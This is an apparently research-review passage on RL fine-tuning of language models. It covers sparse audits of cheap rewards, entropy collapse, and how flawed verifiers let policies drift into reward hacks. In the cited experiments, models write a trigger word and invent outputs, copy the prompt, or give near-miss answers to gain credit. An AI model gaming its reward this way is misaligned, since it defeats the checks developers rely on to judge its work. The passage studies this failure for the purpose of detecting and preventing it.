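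But the proven ratio between the two times grows slowly. At a starting probability of one in a million, the two powers differ by a factor of only about 2.9, ignoring constants, though the actual delay may be longer than the lower bound. The theorem's conditions are also narrow. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best output must start with a probability below about one in a million, so the 1% example shows the mechanism but falls outside the theorem.

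Similarities between outputs can strengthen or weaken the effect, because outputs that share features also share parts of their updates. If making the mediocre output more likely tends to make the best one less likely, the policy may never reach the best output. But if the two are similar enough, moving towards the mediocre output can help the policy reach the best one.

The most relevant result for audits is a corollary that swaps the true and proxy rewards. Suppose the proxy reward assigns 0.8 to a bad output and 1 to the best output. Training on the proxy for long enough would give the right policy, because the proxy still ranks the best output first. But if the bad output is much more common at the start, the run can stall on it for a very long time. Audits may therefore still be needed even when the proxy ranks the best output first.

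### Errors in very improbable outputs

Shang and colleagues' result on benign errors, in which the cheap reward is wrong only about rare outputs, comes with an explicit bound. Let q be the combined starting probability of those outputs, D the largest error in their rewards, and h the amount of training, measured as the learning rate times the number of steps. If each output has its own logit, training on the cheap reward and training on the true reward give policies that differ by at most ε throughout the run, provided that

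q ≤ 2ε / (D × e^(10h))

The difference here is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities the two policies give to the same set of outputs. The theorem also covers outputs that share features, and its exponent is larger when their feature vectors are longer.

The theorem assumes exact gradients, in which every output contributes to every update, so the result holds even when no output goes unsampled. Even if an expert graded every possible output, a policy that has committed too early would barely change, because the softmax gradient weights each output's contribution by its probability.

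The bound is very conservative. In the earlier example, A is worth 0.5, B is truly worth 1 and the proxy reward gives B nothing. Training the single logit gap between them at a learning rate of 0.1 is equivalent to training two separate logits at 0.05. If B starts with a probability of one in a million, the theorem guarantees a difference of at most 1% for only about 20 steps. Direct calculation shows that the difference stays below 1% for about 20 million steps, because the time an output needs to become common is roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability.

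Sparse audits have the same average effect, but they concentrate it in very few runs instead of making a negligible change in every run. Over 10,000 steps at an audit rate of 1%, the chance that any audit lands on this B is about one in 10,000. If one does, the gap jumps by 10 and B's probability rises from one in a million to about 2% in a single step. In the other runs, audits change nothing. A developer who expects the cheap reward to miss rare but excellent answers would therefore gain little from grading more of the policy's own samples. Those answers first have to become more common, for instance through training on examples of them.

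### Convergence in the limit and a finite number of audits

These results are all consistent with plain softmax gradient training eventually reaching the best output. Standard optimisation theory does not guarantee that it will, because it shows only that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, and the gradient is zero at every deterministic policy, good or bad.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) prove the stronger result in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*. They study a policy with a fixed set of outputs, bounded noisy rewards and no two outputs with the same average reward. They prove that the plain gradient with a small constant learning rate reaches the best output with probability 1, and that the shortfall shrinks as 1/t. Earlier proofs for noisy rewards mostly controlled the noise by shrinking the learning rate over time or adding a penalty. Mei, Zhong and colleagues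 show that neither is necessary, because the noise in the updates fades as progress slows.

*Small steps no more* extends the convergence result to any constant learning rate, however large. The proof first shows that the policy can't end up sampling only one output forever. An output that the policy samples only finitely often keeps a bounded logit. If the policy eventually sampled only one output, every logit would stay bounded, so every output's probability would stay above some fixed minimum. The policy would then keep sampling all of them, which is a contradiction.

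The policy cannot alternate forever between inferior outputs. If it did, the worst of them would eventually be worth less than the policy's average, so its logit could not grow without limit. The best output's logit would also stay bounded, because the policy would sample that output only finitely often. The ratio between the two outputs' probabilities would then stay bounded, but the proof shows that this ratio must be unbounded if the policy samples one output infinitely often and the other only finitely often.

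At a fixed audit rate, the inverse-probability correction fits these assumptions because it produces a noisy but bounded reward whose average is the true reward. So in the original two-output example, every run would converge to B if training continued forever, at any audit rate above zero and any constant learning rate.

The theorem doesn't limit how long convergence can take, though. The paper gives a rate of convergence, but it holds only after some unspecified time, by which the policy already gives the best output at least half of the probability. The paper's simulations used four outputs with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate. All runs converged at learning rates of 1 and 10, but one run at 100 and three at 1,000 were still far from the best reward at the end. Runs that found the best output finished faster at the higher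 learning rates, so a few quick successes would have been misleading about the risk.

A small learning rate has a firmer guarantee but may be impractical. In the audit example, where rewards go up to 100, Mei, Zhong and colleagues limit the learning rate to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. At that rate, raising B's probability from 50% to 90% would take about 6 billion steps, even with exact gradients. The condition from Baudry and colleagues allows a rate of 0.0038 in the same example, so most of the strictness of the first limit comes from the method of proof.

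In the original example, the share of runs that have had an informative audit can approach 100% very slowly. B's probability is about 20/t late in training, so at an audit rate of 1%, the share of runs without an informative audit shrinks as t^(−0.2). Halving that share takes 32 times as much training. At an audit rate of 0.1%, the exponent is −0.02 and halving takes about 10¹⁵ times as much training. At 10%, the exponent is −2 and halving takes about 1.4 times as much.

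These differences matter even more when the developer pays for each audit. After 10,000 steps and 100 audits, 24% of runs have had no informative audit. Continuing at the same audit rate until that share falls to 12% takes 320,000 steps and 3,200 audits. Doubling the audit rate from the start reduces the share to about 6% after 10,000 steps and 200 audits.

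## How fast entropy falls in language-model training, and why

A language model chooses its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training software usually logs the average entropy of these choices, and researchers who report entropy collapse usually mean a fast fall in that average. The bandit examples instead concern the probability of one particular output. The chance that a rare behaviour appears in an audit depends on that behaviour's probability, which can shrink while the logged entropy hardly changes.

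### Tokens, answers and strategies

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over positions, answers and prompts. The entropy of the whole answer is the expected sum of the next-token entropies along it, so it is far larger. If every answer has 1,000 tokens and the token entropy is 0.018, the whole-answer entropy is 18, as high as for 66 million equally likely answers. Most of those answers may differ only in their wording.

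*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) therefore distinguishes a third level. It groups correct answers to a maths problem by their core method and calls each group a solution mode, or strategy. The entropy of the correct answers is the entropy of the strategies plus the average entropy of the wording within each strategy. Raising e to the power of the strategy entropy gives the effective number of strategies, which is 2 for two equally likely strategies and close to 1 if one dominates.

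The combined probability of all the answers that contain a behaviour, however they are worded, is what matters for audits. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token answer decides between an honest method and a hack. If the two are equally likely, that token has an entropy of 0.69. If training then reduces the honest method to one answer in a thousand, audits of it become 500 times rarer. The token's entropy falls to 0.008, but the logged average over the whole answer falls by only 0.0007.

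### Why entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain the fall with a short derivation, which they adapt from earlier work by Jiacai Liu. For a softmax policy, the slope of the entropy H with respect to one token's logit is

∂H/∂z(a) = −π(a) (log π(a) + H)

If training changes each logit by a small amount Δz(a), the total change in entropy is approximately the sum of slope times change over all tokens. Since the average of log π under the policy is −H, that sum is a covariance:

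ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) (log π(a) + H) Δz(a) = −Cov(log π, Δz)

Entropy therefore falls when the logits that rise most belong to tokens that were already likely. Under the plain policy gradient, the average change in a logit is the learning rate times the token's probability times its advantage, which gives

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, πA)

The natural gradient drops the extra factor of π, so the change is −η Cov(log π, A).

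A policy that gives one output probability 0.7 and three others 0.1 each has entropy H = 0.94. If only the common output earns a reward of 1, its advantage is 0.3, each of the others has an advantage of −0.7, and a plain gradient step lowers entropy by about 0.11 times the learning rate. If only one of the rare outputs earns the reward, entropy rises by about 0.04 times the learning rate. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that raising a single logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above exp(−H), which is 0.39 here, and raises entropy if it is below.

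A real update on a sampled token also moves the other logits. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the first-order change in entropy is the advantage times a factor that depends only on the sampled token and the distribution it came from. In the same example, an update with an advantage of 1 changes entropy by −0.16 times the learning rate if the policy samples the common output, and by +0.38 times the learning rate if it samples a rare one. The policy samples the common output seven times in ten, so most updates that make the sampled output more likely lower entropy, while the rest raise it by a larger amount. These changes average to zero when every output gets the same advantage.

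Because the covariance is linear in the advantage, the inverse-probability correction makes the average first-order change in entropy the same as under full expert grading. An audit that catches a common hack gives a large negative advantage to a likely output, which raises entropy sharply. Until such an audit occurs, the proxy reward alone determines the covariance, and entropy falls whenever that reward tends to be higher for likely outputs.

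Cui and colleagues compared the formula with a GRPO run on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, treating each complete answer as one action. The covariance started large, then shrank but stayed positive, and the rate at which entropy fell followed a similar curve. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also describes the covariance as mostly positive during training. Cui and colleagues attribute the positive covariance to calibration, meaning that the answers a pretrained model gives high probability also tend to be correct. The covariance was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, so the policy should converge soonest on prompts where it already scores well.

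A small number of tokens account for much of the fall in entropy. At the first training step, the average token contributed 0.003 to the covariance, while the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Cui and colleagues could change how entropy evolved throughout training by restricting updates on just 0.01% to 0.1% of tokens.

Later tests support the part of the derivation that uses logit changes more than the part that uses advantages. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, recorded the covariance between log-probability and advantage in five training set-ups and found that it correlated only weakly with the actual change in entropy. Yu and colleagues replaced advantage with the logit changes measured between checkpoints. The covariance between log-probability and these changes predicted the direction of the entropy change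 in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in its size.

The step from logit changes to entropy thus holds up well. The step from advantages to logit changes is weaker because it assumes plain gradient updates and a separate logit for every token in every context. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) explains that an update on one token must therefore barely affect the logits of the others. However, all the logits in a language model depend on shared parameters. Jin and colleagues suspect that the optimiser also contributes to the problem, because AdamW rescales each parameter's update using its past gradients.

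### Whether accuracy costs entropy

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve that links entropy to accuracy on test problems:

R = b − a exp(H)

The experiments covered 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on maths and coding problems. Two coefficients, a and b, were enough to describe each run. For the Qwen2.5 family, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding. The coefficients hardly changed between three training algorithms and varied smoothly with model size.

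At zero entropy the formula gives an accuracy of b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling. In their view, a policy gains accuracy by losing entropy, so it stops improving when its entropy reaches zero. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives the same form of curve, but only if the ideal policy earns an average reward of 1 and the learning rate shrinks exponentially on a particular schedule.

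The fit covers runs without an entropy bonus or a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Cui and colleagues say it may not be universal, since other groups saw different entropy patterns with other models or with off-policy data. They also chose tasks with checkable answers to avoid reward hacking. If the training reward can be hacked, we have no reason to expect the curve to predict the true reward.

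Jin and colleagues dispute that gains in accuracy require a loss of entropy. They used an adaptive entropy bonus to keep entropy near its value before training, about 0.37. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, kept rising and reached 34.0%, compared with 31.4% without the bonus. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, however, the two runs were nearly level, at 45.4% and 45.0%. Cui and colleagues' own results also support this view. When they penalised updates on high-covariance tokens, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as in the plain run, and accuracy improved. So the curve describes what happens when nobody controls entropy, rather than a trade-off that every policy must make.

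### What speeds up the fall

Jin and colleagues varied one part of the training at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, using batches of 256 prompts with 16 answers per prompt. In the table, accuracy is the average share of correct answers over the five maths benchmarks. The last column gives pass@64, the average share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

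| Training run | Final token entropy | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Four updates, no negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Four updates, no positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
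| Upper clipping limit raised to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower clipping limit reduced to 0.72 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Lower clipping limit raised to 0.88 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

The sign of the advantage made the largest difference. Entropy ended at 0.015 with only positive and zero advantages, but rose to 0.884, more than twice its starting value, with only negative and zero advantages. Most sampled tokens are already likely, so rewarding samples mainly makes likely tokens likelier, and penalising samples mainly makes them less likely. But penalising a token that is already unlikely also sharpens the distribution, as Yu and colleagues point out.

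A hack that escapes audit usually has a positive advantage, so it belongs to the class of updates that reduces entropy fastest.

Repeated updates on the same batch also sped up the fall. Going from one update to four cut the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018. The extra updates raised the training reward, but accuracy on the maths benchmarks rose by less than a point. They also increase the ratio of learning to auditing, which mattered so much in the bandit example. At an audit rate of 1%, a batch of 4,096 answers contains about 41 audits whether the policy is updated once or four times before the next batch.

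*Clipping* limits how far those repeated updates can go. GRPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when the policy wrote the batch. By default, a rewarded token stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and a penalised token stops once it falls below 0.8. The upper limit mainly restrains rare tokens. A token that starts at 1% reaches it at 1.2%, but one that starts above 83% cannot reach it, because its probability cannot exceed 100%. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 therefore gave rare rewarded tokens more room to grow, and entropy ended at 0.539 instead of 0.018. Reducing the lower limit to 0.72 let penalised rare tokens shrink further, and entropy ended slightly lower than with the default limits.

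Narrower data had a similar effect. With one update per batch, final entropy was 0.118 on the full dataset and about 0.09 on subsets of 1,246 problems. On 616 problems, it was 0.029 for a random subset and 0.024 for one taken from the nine largest clusters of similar prompts. Clustered subsets mostly gave lower entropy than random ones of the same size, but at 5,031 problems the random subset gave lower entropy. The model trained on 616 clustered problems was about as accurate as the full-data model (45.1% against 44.1%), but it solved fewer problems at least once in 64 attempts (69.6% against 74.4%). Concentrating training on a few well-understood prompts so that experts can check them more cheaply may therefore speed up the collapse.

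Jin and colleagues repeated some of these runs on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Final entropy was again lower with more updates per batch, at 0.136 with one update and 0.038 with four. With four updates, final entropy was 2.18 after training without positive advantages and 0.028 after training without negative ones. The evidence on clipping and narrow data comes only from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### How many audits arrive before the collapse

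Averaged over Cui and colleagues' 11 models, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps, or the first twelfth of training. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%. In the earlier two-output example, training on the cheap reward alone would similarly produce 83% of the entropy loss over 10,000 steps in the first twelfth of the run.

If the audit rate is constant and each step uses the same number of rollouts, only a twelfth of a run's audits happen in the first 200 steps. The rest are of outputs from a policy that has already lost most of its entropy.

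The number of audits depends on whether the batch size that Cui and colleagues report counts prompts or single answers. They sampled 512 prompts with 8 answers each, then updated the policy in batches of 256. If each batch contained 256 prompts with all their answers, 200 steps used about 410,000 rollouts, or about 4,100 audits at a rate of 1%. If each batch contained 256 single answers, 200 steps used 51,200 rollouts and 512 audits. Both counts leave out the prompts they discarded because the answers were all correct or all incorrect.

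Even 512 audits are far more than the hundred in the two-output example, and enough to catch a common error. If a tenth of all answers were hacks, about 51 of the 512 audits would catch one. But suppose the cheap reward wrongly rejects a good behaviour that appears in one answer per thousand. Then 512 audits would find it 0.5 times on average, and about 60% of runs would never find it. With 4,100 audits, the average rises to 4, and under 2% of runs would never find it. These figures assume that the behaviour's probability stays constant. If training on the cheap reward lowers that probability during those steps, as in the bandit example, fewer audits will find the behaviour.

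Collapse can also be much faster. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters for one pass over 8,000 maths problems, sampling eight answers to each. One method, a GRPO variant called GTPO, brought token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of the run. The models produced 16,000 answers in that quarter, so an audit rate of 1% would have produced 160 audits. A behaviour present in 1% of answers would have appeared in 1.6 of those audits on average, and in one run out of five it would have appeared in none.

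Any single prompt gets even fewer audits. With eight answers per prompt and an audit rate of 1%, the chance that an expert sees at least one of them is 7.7%. The bandit calculations assumed that each prompt needed its own correction. A language model can apply what it learns on one prompt to others, so those calculations are too pessimistic when the same hack works on many prompts. But audits of other prompts do little to correct an error specific to one prompt.

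### Entropy as a warning sign

Token entropy is easy to log, but a low value doesn't necessarily mean that training has gone wrong. Jin and colleagues measured the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy, on a scale from −1 to 1. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, so lower entropy went with better coding, even though the model had trained only on maths. On the five maths benchmarks, the correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.42. On IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, the correlation was 0.63 for Qwen and −0.83 for Llama. An entropy threshold that worked for one model and task could therefore be misleading for another.

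In Jin and colleagues' experiments, training without negative advantages and training without positive ones led to final entropies that differed about 60-fold, yet accuracy was 42.3% and 42.7%. They measured entropy at the end of each run but accuracy at the checkpoint that did best on one of the benchmarks, so the accuracy figures would not show any late decline.

The runs with low entropy did solve a narrower range of problems. The three that ended with entropy below 0.02 solved between 67.7% and 71.3% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, while the three trained runs that ended above 0.1 all solved more than 73%. Two of the three low-entropy runs solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained model. This measure captures fairly rare successes that barely affect average accuracy. A policy that gets a problem right only 1% of the time has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in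 64 attempts.

Yu and colleagues also found that the loss of entropy reduced accuracy only slightly but left models able to solve fewer problems over many attempts. After their near-zero-entropy GTPO runs, the smaller model solved 61.0% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, when it always chose its most likely next token, and the larger one solved 71.0%. Ordinary GRPO reached 63.8% and 71.8%. But the share of problems that the models failed to solve in any of 64 attempts doubled after GTPO training, from 7.2% to 14.4% for the smaller model and from 5.2% to 10.4% for the larger.

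The same two runs, whose policies had almost no token entropy, kept the fewest strategies, with 84% and 86% of the starting model's effective number. Retention can be this high even after a collapse, because the effective number can never fall below 1. If the starting model used an effective 1.2 strategies per problem, a complete collapse to a single strategy would leave 83% retention. The measure is also insensitive to rare strategies. If one of two strategies falls from 1% to 0.01%, retention is still 95%, although audits of that strategy become a hundred times rarer.

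Trained models with higher strategy retention tended to solve more problems in 64 attempts, but Yu and colleagues had only six runs at one model size and five at the other, and they call the link exploratory. They used one random seed and one model family. They also used a model to sort the answers into strategies, with a human check on its labels.

A fall in entropy may also be a sign of progress. In all 12 of the trained models that Yu and colleagues compared, token entropy was higher in failed answers than in successful ones. The difference was still clear for 10 of the 12 when they compared only questions on which a model both succeeded and failed. A policy that fails less often will therefore tend to have lower entropy. But a proxy reward also counts hacks as successes, so entropy would fall in the same way if a policy replaced varied failures with one confident hack.

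Collapse also makes the model's confidence less informative. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the gap between them, and the problem was worse in runs with lower entropy. Low confidence would therefore be a less reliable way to choose answers for audit just when the policy had become hardest to correct.

Token entropy is a good measure of variety in wording. Its rank correlation with the share of distinct word sequences in the model's answers was about 0.88 for Qwen and 0.89 for Llama. But token entropy would have to be extraordinarily low to prove that a behaviour had become rare. Whole-answer entropy is at least as large as the entropy of whether an answer contains the behaviour, which is 0.056 for a behaviour with a probability of 1%. In answers of 1,000 tokens, the average token entropy would therefore have to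 be below 0.000056 to rule out every alternative with a probability between 1% and 99%. The lowest final value in Jin and colleagues' table, 0.015, is about 260 times that. High entropy isn't reassuring either, because the variety may be entirely in the wording or in failed answers.

Counting how often a behaviour appears in sampled answers is more direct. If none of 4,096 answers contains it, its probability is below about 0.07% with 95% confidence. If experts audit 1% of rollouts, they would audit a behaviour at that limit about once in every 140,000 rollouts. But a developer can count only behaviours that someone has thought to look for and can recognise easily. A good method that nobody anticipated, and that the cheap reward marks as wrong, can disappear without affecting any of these measurements.

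## Settling into behaviour that the cheap reward accepts

A policy's wording can also stay varied while nearly all of its probability moves into a class of bad outputs that the cheap reward accepts, such as answers that are close but wrong. Once the cheap reward accepts everything the policy writes, every advantage is zero, so the policy stops changing and its entropy levels off, even if every output is a reward hack.

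### Random and systematic errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect *verifier*, the automatic check that supplies the cheap reward. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 problems per step and four answers per problem. They set the difficulty so that both models started with an average reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 when trained with a perfect verifier.

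A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct answer that it rejects. Some of the planted errors were random, so the verifier gave the wrong verdict on a fixed share of wrong answers or of correct ones. Others were systematic, meaning they depended on the output. For example, one verifier accepted any answer within 10% of the true value, and another accepted any output containing the word "python". The table gives the share of correct answers on 500 new problems and the share of those problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

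| Verifier during training | Qwen, correct | Qwen, solved in 16 | OLMo, correct | OLMo, solved in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 86.2% | 16.2% | 75.8% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 89.2% | 87.4% | 92.8% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 89.4% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 87.4% | 54.3% | 70.4% |
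| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 90.0% | 54.3% | 82.6% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 21.2% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo still finished well short when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. If a verifier accepts half of wrong answers at random, a wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.5 and a correct one gets 1, and this gap remains however the policy changes. A systematic false positive rewards one class of wrong answers as much as correct ones, so the policy can learn to produce that class.

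Systematic false negatives did much less harm. One verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, because they could give correct answers in another form that the verifier accepted. In the earlier two-output example, output B had no such alternative.

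The pattern of plateaus and collapses was the same across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

### Why learning stops

When the verifier accepted near misses, the share of wrong answers it accepted (its *false-positive rate*) rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, a tenth of the way through training. It also accepted the correct answers, so almost every rollout earned a reward of 1.

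GRPO and DAPO learn only from differences in reward between answers to the same problem. If the verifier accepts half of all answers, 87.5% of groups of four contain both accepted and rejected answers. At 99% acceptance, only 3.9% of groups do, and at 99.9%, 0.4%. The policy then keeps roughly the mix of right and wrong answers it had when acceptance approached 100%.

Audits could still help at this kind of plateau. At an audit rate of 1%, there would be 128 audits in the first 50 steps and about 1,150 in the other 450. If accuracy stayed at the level in the table, nearly a third of Qwen's audits and almost half of OLMo's would catch a wrong answer. The cheap reward would no longer counteract the audits, and correct answers would still be common enough to reinforce. After training on "python", nearly every audit would catch a hack, but Qwen gave a correct answer only about once in 170 attempts,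 so audits would rarely find one to reinforce.

Egashira and colleagues tested something similar by switching to a perfect verifier at regular intervals. When they used it for one step in ten, training that had plateaued before was mostly just delayed. With "python", training still collapsed, though slightly more slowly, and using the perfect verifier every second step prevented this. Unlike audits with the inverse-probability correction, these true grades carried no extra weight, so a hack still earned 0.9 on average at one perfect step in ten. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then gave every output the same reward, so the policy learned only from the perfect steps.

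In another test, the faulty verifier accepted wrong answers containing the trigger only some of the time. This amounts to auditing a random share of rollouts and replacing their cheap reward with the true one. When the trigger was "python", replacing 20% of these rewards prevented a complete collapse, but training was still badly delayed. When 50% were replaced, the policy no longer exploited the error and learned almost as fast as with a perfect verifier.

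### Which behaviours take over

The two trigger words had such different effects because each led to a different style of answer. After training on "Certainly", the models opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly. After training on "python", they wrote Python-like code and then presented a made-up number as its output.

Egashira and colleagues measured this association with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

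C(t) = average of A\*(y) over the outputs y that contain t

Here A\* is the advantage calculated from the true reward. C(t) is positive if outputs containing the trigger are better than average, and negative if they are worse.

To test how well it predicted the outcome, they took 10,240 answers from OLMo before training and picked three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then did about 60 training runs of up to 300 steps, each with a verifier that also accepted any output containing one of those phrases. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern.

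| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause plateaus, even when they were fairly rare at the start. Correct answers often contain such a phrase, so reinforcing them also makes the phrase more common, until the verifier accepts nearly every answer.

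If the conditional advantage was negative, the starting frequency mattered more. Rare phrases tended to disappear as correct answers without them gained probability, and the policy learned normally. Common phrases tended to take over and lower the true reward. The last two phrases in the table have almost the same conditional advantage, yet one run ended at 0.89 and the other at 0.02. Frequency may not be the only reason, because "reason step by" is also part of the prompt and copying may be easy to learn. The model in that run ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

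A verifier error does no harm if the policy never produces the output that triggers it. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote the trigger "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of experiments on verifier errors, draws the same general conclusion. But in one maths experiment in the review, the policy discovered errors in a judge that nobody had planted. Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, and 88% of the false positives were empty outputs.

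A verifier's error rate before training is a poor guide to how much it will harm the model. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, the verifier made fewer errors at the start, but both models ended up worse, especially OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range led the models to consistently over- or underestimate.

Whether many prompts share the same error may also matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of hacking. In the first, the policy merely inherits it from the base model, and in the second, reinforcement learning amplifies it. Its experiments hold the false-positive rate fixed and vary how many prompts share the same wrongly accepted answer. According to its subtitle, this sharing can both suppress and amplify hacking.

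### How the share of hacks grows

Moya and colleagues derive a condition for when hacks gain ground among accepted answers. They divide outputs into correct answers (G), hacks (H) and rejected answers (N), and assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and q the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises that logarithm fastest. With exact gradients and very small steps, the log-odds of a hack among accepted outputs, z = log(q / (1 − q)), change at the rate

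dz/dt = p(1 − p) [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² ]

The share of hacks grows when the sum in square brackets is positive. Moya and colleagues call the first term *leakage*. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. For example, if correct answers are tidier than rejected ones and hacks are tidier still, training towards tidiness would help hacks most. Leakage can also be negative, which holds hacks back.

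The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative. It is proportional to q, so it grows with the share of hacks, and this produces the feedback loop described earlier. The loop can also run in reverse. If leakage is negative and outweighs hack bias, the share of hacks shrinks and hack bias shrinks with it. The dividing line is

q = − leakage / |s_H − s_G|²

For a softmax policy with one prompt and one output in each group, leakage is −1 and the squared distance is 2, so hacks gain share if they make up more than half of accepted outputs. The two outputs earn the same reward, so the more common one grows faster. For example, if hacks have a probability of 0.3 and correct answers 0.2, the log-odds of a hack against a correct answer rise at a rate of 0.05. If those probabilities are swapped, the log-odds fall at the same rate.

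That simple rule would not have predicted the collapse with "reason step by", since the phrase appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's outputs and about 16% of its answers were correct. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and copying the prompt works on every problem, while the correct answer changes from one problem to the next, so leakage may have been higher than in the one-prompt example.

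The mixture eventually stops changing because of the factor p(1 − p). As acceptance approaches 100%, the growth rate approaches zero, whatever the share of hacks. A plateau and a collapse can both end this way, but they differ in how far hacks have spread by the time the verifier accepts nearly every output.

Moya and colleagues tested the condition on a problem with eight prompts, where the verifier accepted two thirds of outputs at the start. Leakage was −1 and hack bias was 4q, so the dividing line was a 25% share of hacks. When hacks started at 10%, acceptance and correctness both rose throughout. When they started at 30%, acceptance kept rising, but correctness rose at first and then fell. When they started at 50%, correctness fell from the beginning.

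The 30% case shows how a growing share of hacks can go along with better performance for a while. The probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q), and it changes at the rate

(1 − q) dp/dt − p dq/dt

At the start of that run, rising acceptance adds about 0.035 to correctness per unit of training time, and the shift towards hacks subtracts only 0.006. When the run starts from a 50% share, rising acceptance adds 0.031 and the shift subtracts 0.037, so correctness falls immediately. An early improvement in true performance is therefore weak evidence that training is going well.

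The starting share does not determine the outcome by itself either. Moya and colleagues kept it at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected answers, which made the initial leakage either +1 or −3. Correctness rose briefly and then fell when the leakage started at +1, but rose throughout when it started at −3.

The condition assumes exact gradients and holds only at the current policy, because the gradients change during training. But a language model trained with sampled answers and an adaptive optimiser showed the same pattern. Qwen2-0.5B had to replace digits according to a rule, and the verifier checked only the last two of the answer's 12 digits. Every prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were reliable, so copying it was a hack. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The share of accepted answers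 that were hacks rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. The run used 320 answers, so an audit rate of 1% would have produced about three audits.

### Partial credit

A cheap reward can also stall a policy without giving any bad output the maximum score. Shang and colleagues, whose theorem shows that common but mediocre outputs can delay training, tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow pairs of instructions. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Training used GRPO for 1,000 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 96 responses per prompt. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

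Partial credit could leave the harder instruction unlearned if the model followed the other one much more often at the start. In that case, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward learned both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the model followed both instructions about equally often at the start, both rewards tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed similar patterns with other pairs of instructions.

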